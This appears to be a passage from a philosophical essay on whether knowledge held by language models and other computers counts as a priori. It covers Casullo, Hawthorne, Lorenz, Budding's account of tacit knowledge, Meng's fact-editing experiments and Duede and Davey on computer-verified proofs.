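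Casullo argues that if past experience makes someone skilful, and she is justified only because she is skilful, then experience helps to justify her judgement without being evidence for it. In his view, that is enough to make the judgement a posteriori. But Williamson thinks that people may rely on similarly trained skills to know that whoever knows something believes it, and many philosophers regard this knowledge as a priori. Casullo replies that those philosophers should reject Williamson's account of how we know it. *Experience and reasoning*, which defends Williamson, argues that two replies to him fail, one because it doesn't count some of the clearest cases of a priori knowledge as a priori, and the other because it counts some of the clearest cases of a posteriori knowledge as a priori.

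Under Casullo's rule, the model's proof is a posteriori if its trained skill is part of what justifies the theorem. It can be a priori if the algebra alone justifies the theorem and the skill only helps the model find the proof. The second description seems better for a proof this short. A reader can check the algebra without knowing anything about the training text, whereas checking the answer "Paris" requires evidence from outside the model.

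### Hawthorne's gas and the forgotten teacher

John Hawthorne attacked the distinction on different grounds, starting from externalism, the view that whether a person knows something can depend on facts outside her mind. On his account, a person knows something only if she could not easily have made a similar mistake. He imagined a woman walking through an area full of a gas that makes false statements seem obvious. She happens not to breathe any, and believes that all bachelors are men because it seems obvious. She does not know this, because she could easily have breathed the gas and believed that all bachelors are women, but an exact duplicate of her in clean air does know it. If a priori knowledge must never depend on a person's surroundings, hardly anything qualifies. Casullo and Chalmers both reply that even if the gas takes away her knowledge, it need not take away her justification,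 which is what the term "a priori" mainly describes.

Hawthorne also pointed out that a careful proof does not give a mathematician knowledge if experts have told her that it is wrong, or if she has evidence that she is mad. He suggested that her knowledge therefore depends on having had the right experiences. Casullo replied that a woman who sees a barn can lose her knowledge of it if someone tells her that the area is full of fakes, but it doesn't follow that, without such a warning, she knows about the barn from testimony. She only needs to have heard no such warning, just as the mathematician only needs to have had no experiences that undermine her proof.

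Hawthorne's last argument applies to trained models. A student learns some laws of nature from a teacher and later uses the remembered laws to make a prediction. The knowledge is a posteriori if we say the student's method began with the teacher, but a priori if we say it began when the student recalled the laws, because the method then involved no experience. Hawthorne saw no deep mistake in choosing the shorter method. If we make the same choice for a model, its method begins with its finished weights, and its answer "Paris" is a priori.

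Casullo shows a problem with this choice. Suppose the student learned one of the laws from an incompetent teacher who happened to be right about it. The student recalls the law and makes a prediction in exactly the same way, but does not know that the prediction is true, and we can explain why only by referring to the teacher. Similarly, suppose two models have identical weights, but one learned "Paris" from people who knew the capital, and the other from a prankster who matched countries with cities at random and happened to get France right. They calculate their answers identically, but only the first has a good claim to know. If we have to consider training to decide whether a model knows the capital, we should also consider it to decide how the model knows, which makes "Paris" a posteriori.

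### What a species has learned

Another defense of the idea that a model's stored facts are a priori draws on a 1941 paper on Kant by the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. He argued that people are born with ways of perceiving and thinking that evolution has fitted to the world, and compared them to a fish's fins, which suit water before the fish hatches. Such knowledge comes before the individual's experience, but the species acquired it through many encounters with its surroundings.

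Innate knowledge of this kind is awkward for the standard definitions of a priori knowledge. Casullo notes that on one of Hawthorne's definitions, a person born with a mechanism that reliably produced true beliefs about some contingent subject would know those things a priori, and that Hawthorne accepted this result. That definition would allow far more contingent a priori knowledge than Turri's example of the most unlikely event does. Chalmers does not want to call such beliefs a priori, but he admits it is not obvious why they fail to qualify. He considers saying that the ancestors' experience justifies them, or defining a priori justification as justification by reason alone instead of justification that does not depend on experience.

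Training has more in common with the student's lessons than with inheritance, because it fits the weights to sentences that people wrote, often for good reasons. If training is compared to evolution and each conversation to an individual life, the weights do come before any experience in the conversation, as a fish's fins form before it has any experience of water. But training adjusted the same weights that answer a question, whereas a newly hatched fish did not live through the selection of its ancestors. Selection also removed fish with bad fins without leaving the survivors any statements about water.

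Even if we count each conversation as a new individual, "a priori" means only "before this conversation", which is the loose sense in Kant's example of the man who undermines his house. Lorenz's version also gives up the necessity that Kant attached to a priori knowledge. Traits that evolved because they work where a species lives can fail elsewhere, much as a model's habits fail when it treats its training cutoff as the present.

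### Tacit knowledge and belief

So far we have assumed that a model can know things. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some models have at least tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. This is less than having a rule written down in a database, but more than behaving as if one followed a rule. For Davies, a network has tacit knowledge if it meets three conditions:

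- Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs with the same meaning share some property that affects how the network processes them.
- A common mechanism inside the network handles all those inputs, so the network has not simply memorised a separate answer for each wording.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition about shared properties because they represent the same word differently in each context. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. This similarity may be enough for the same mechanism to process those words.

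The main evidence for such a mechanism comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They changed some of a model's weights so that it answered that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome instead of Paris. The model then gave the new location for other wordings of the question, and its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method that Meng's team used may not show where a model stores a fact.

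Some philosophers would not call this knowledge. They say that knowing the capital of France requires the concepts of France and of a capital, which a tacit state may lack. They add that a tacit rule may affect only one task, whereas beliefs affect many kinds of thought and action. Budding sets these objections aside because she mainly wants to explain how models behave. We also cannot use her definition to determine whether an answer is a priori. The same kind of mechanism seems to have produced "Paris" before the edit and "Rome" after it, though "Rome" was false and unsupported.

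*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge. The strictest requires a true belief that fits with everything else the believer accepts. Meta's model Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, so under this definition it did not know that platypuses are mammals. But it could correctly explain why they are, which was enough under a definition that requires justification. The strictest definition may be too demanding, since many people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs.

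Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said the models of the time did not know things and 11% said they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more willing to accept that language models could in theory have knowledge.

### What a mathematician learns from a computer

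People can learn from a model's output even if the model knows nothing. Duede and Davey ask whether a mathematician can gain a priori knowledge in this way, and they begin with a much older program, which was used to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Nobody could check them all by hand.

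Thomas Tymoczko argued two years later that mathematicians knew the theorem only empirically, because they relied on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which is a claim about the world. Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey side with him. The program did what Appel and Haken would have done with enough time, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. They think mathematicians can rely on it as they rely on memory, by inferring the theorem from the reasoning the machine carried out. Mathematicians would lose their right to do this if they had evidence of a fault, but they do not need a premise that there was no fault.

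Duede and Davey admit that the comparison with memory is inexact, because people had to test the computer and the program before relying on them to reason, whereas nobody tests their own memory before using it. They answer that the tests only show that the machine is fit to do the reasoning and are not part of the grounds for the theorem. Fetzer would say that whether the machine carried out the reasoning at all is an empirical question.

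A neural network is harder to treat as an extension of human reasoning. Duede and Davey imagine one trained on examples to tell which cases four colours can handle. It makes no mistakes in tests, then reports that four colours are enough for all 1,834 cases. Nobody can say what method it uses, even though anyone can read its weights. Its test record gives mathematicians a strong inductive reason to believe the four-colour theorem, but not a priori knowledge of it. Burge made the same point about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow.

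The genius might still know the theorem a priori. Similarly, a model's opacity limits what other people can learn by trusting its answers, but does not determine what grounds the model has for those answers. Mathematicians cannot describe how their neurons produce a proof either.

People don't have to trust a model if they can check what it produces. In one case Duede and Davey discuss, a language model wrote programs that searched for large cap sets. In eight dimensions, these are collections of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of three in every position. The search found a set of 512 strings, while the largest previously known had 496. Any two strings determine the third that would break the rule, so a full check covers 130,816 pairs. Most people would use a short program for that, but they would understand exactly what the program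 was doing.

Duede and Davey apply the same idea to proofs that are too long for anyone to read. The model must write its proof in a formal language, and a transparent proof checker then verifies every step. The mathematician learns from the checker, not from the model, that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true. On this account she knows it a priori, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has a version in Lean, seems to be an example. The mathematician still has to read the formal statement to make sure it is the theorem she cares about.

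Williamson also values computer checking, but he takes it as further evidence that proofs depend on forms that people or machines have to recognise, and not only on abstract ideas. His reason is that a checker works by comparing strings of symbols. It might check, for example, whether one line consists of "if", a second line, "then" and a third line.

A checker cannot give anyone a priori knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, because someone would still have to find out whether the premises were true.
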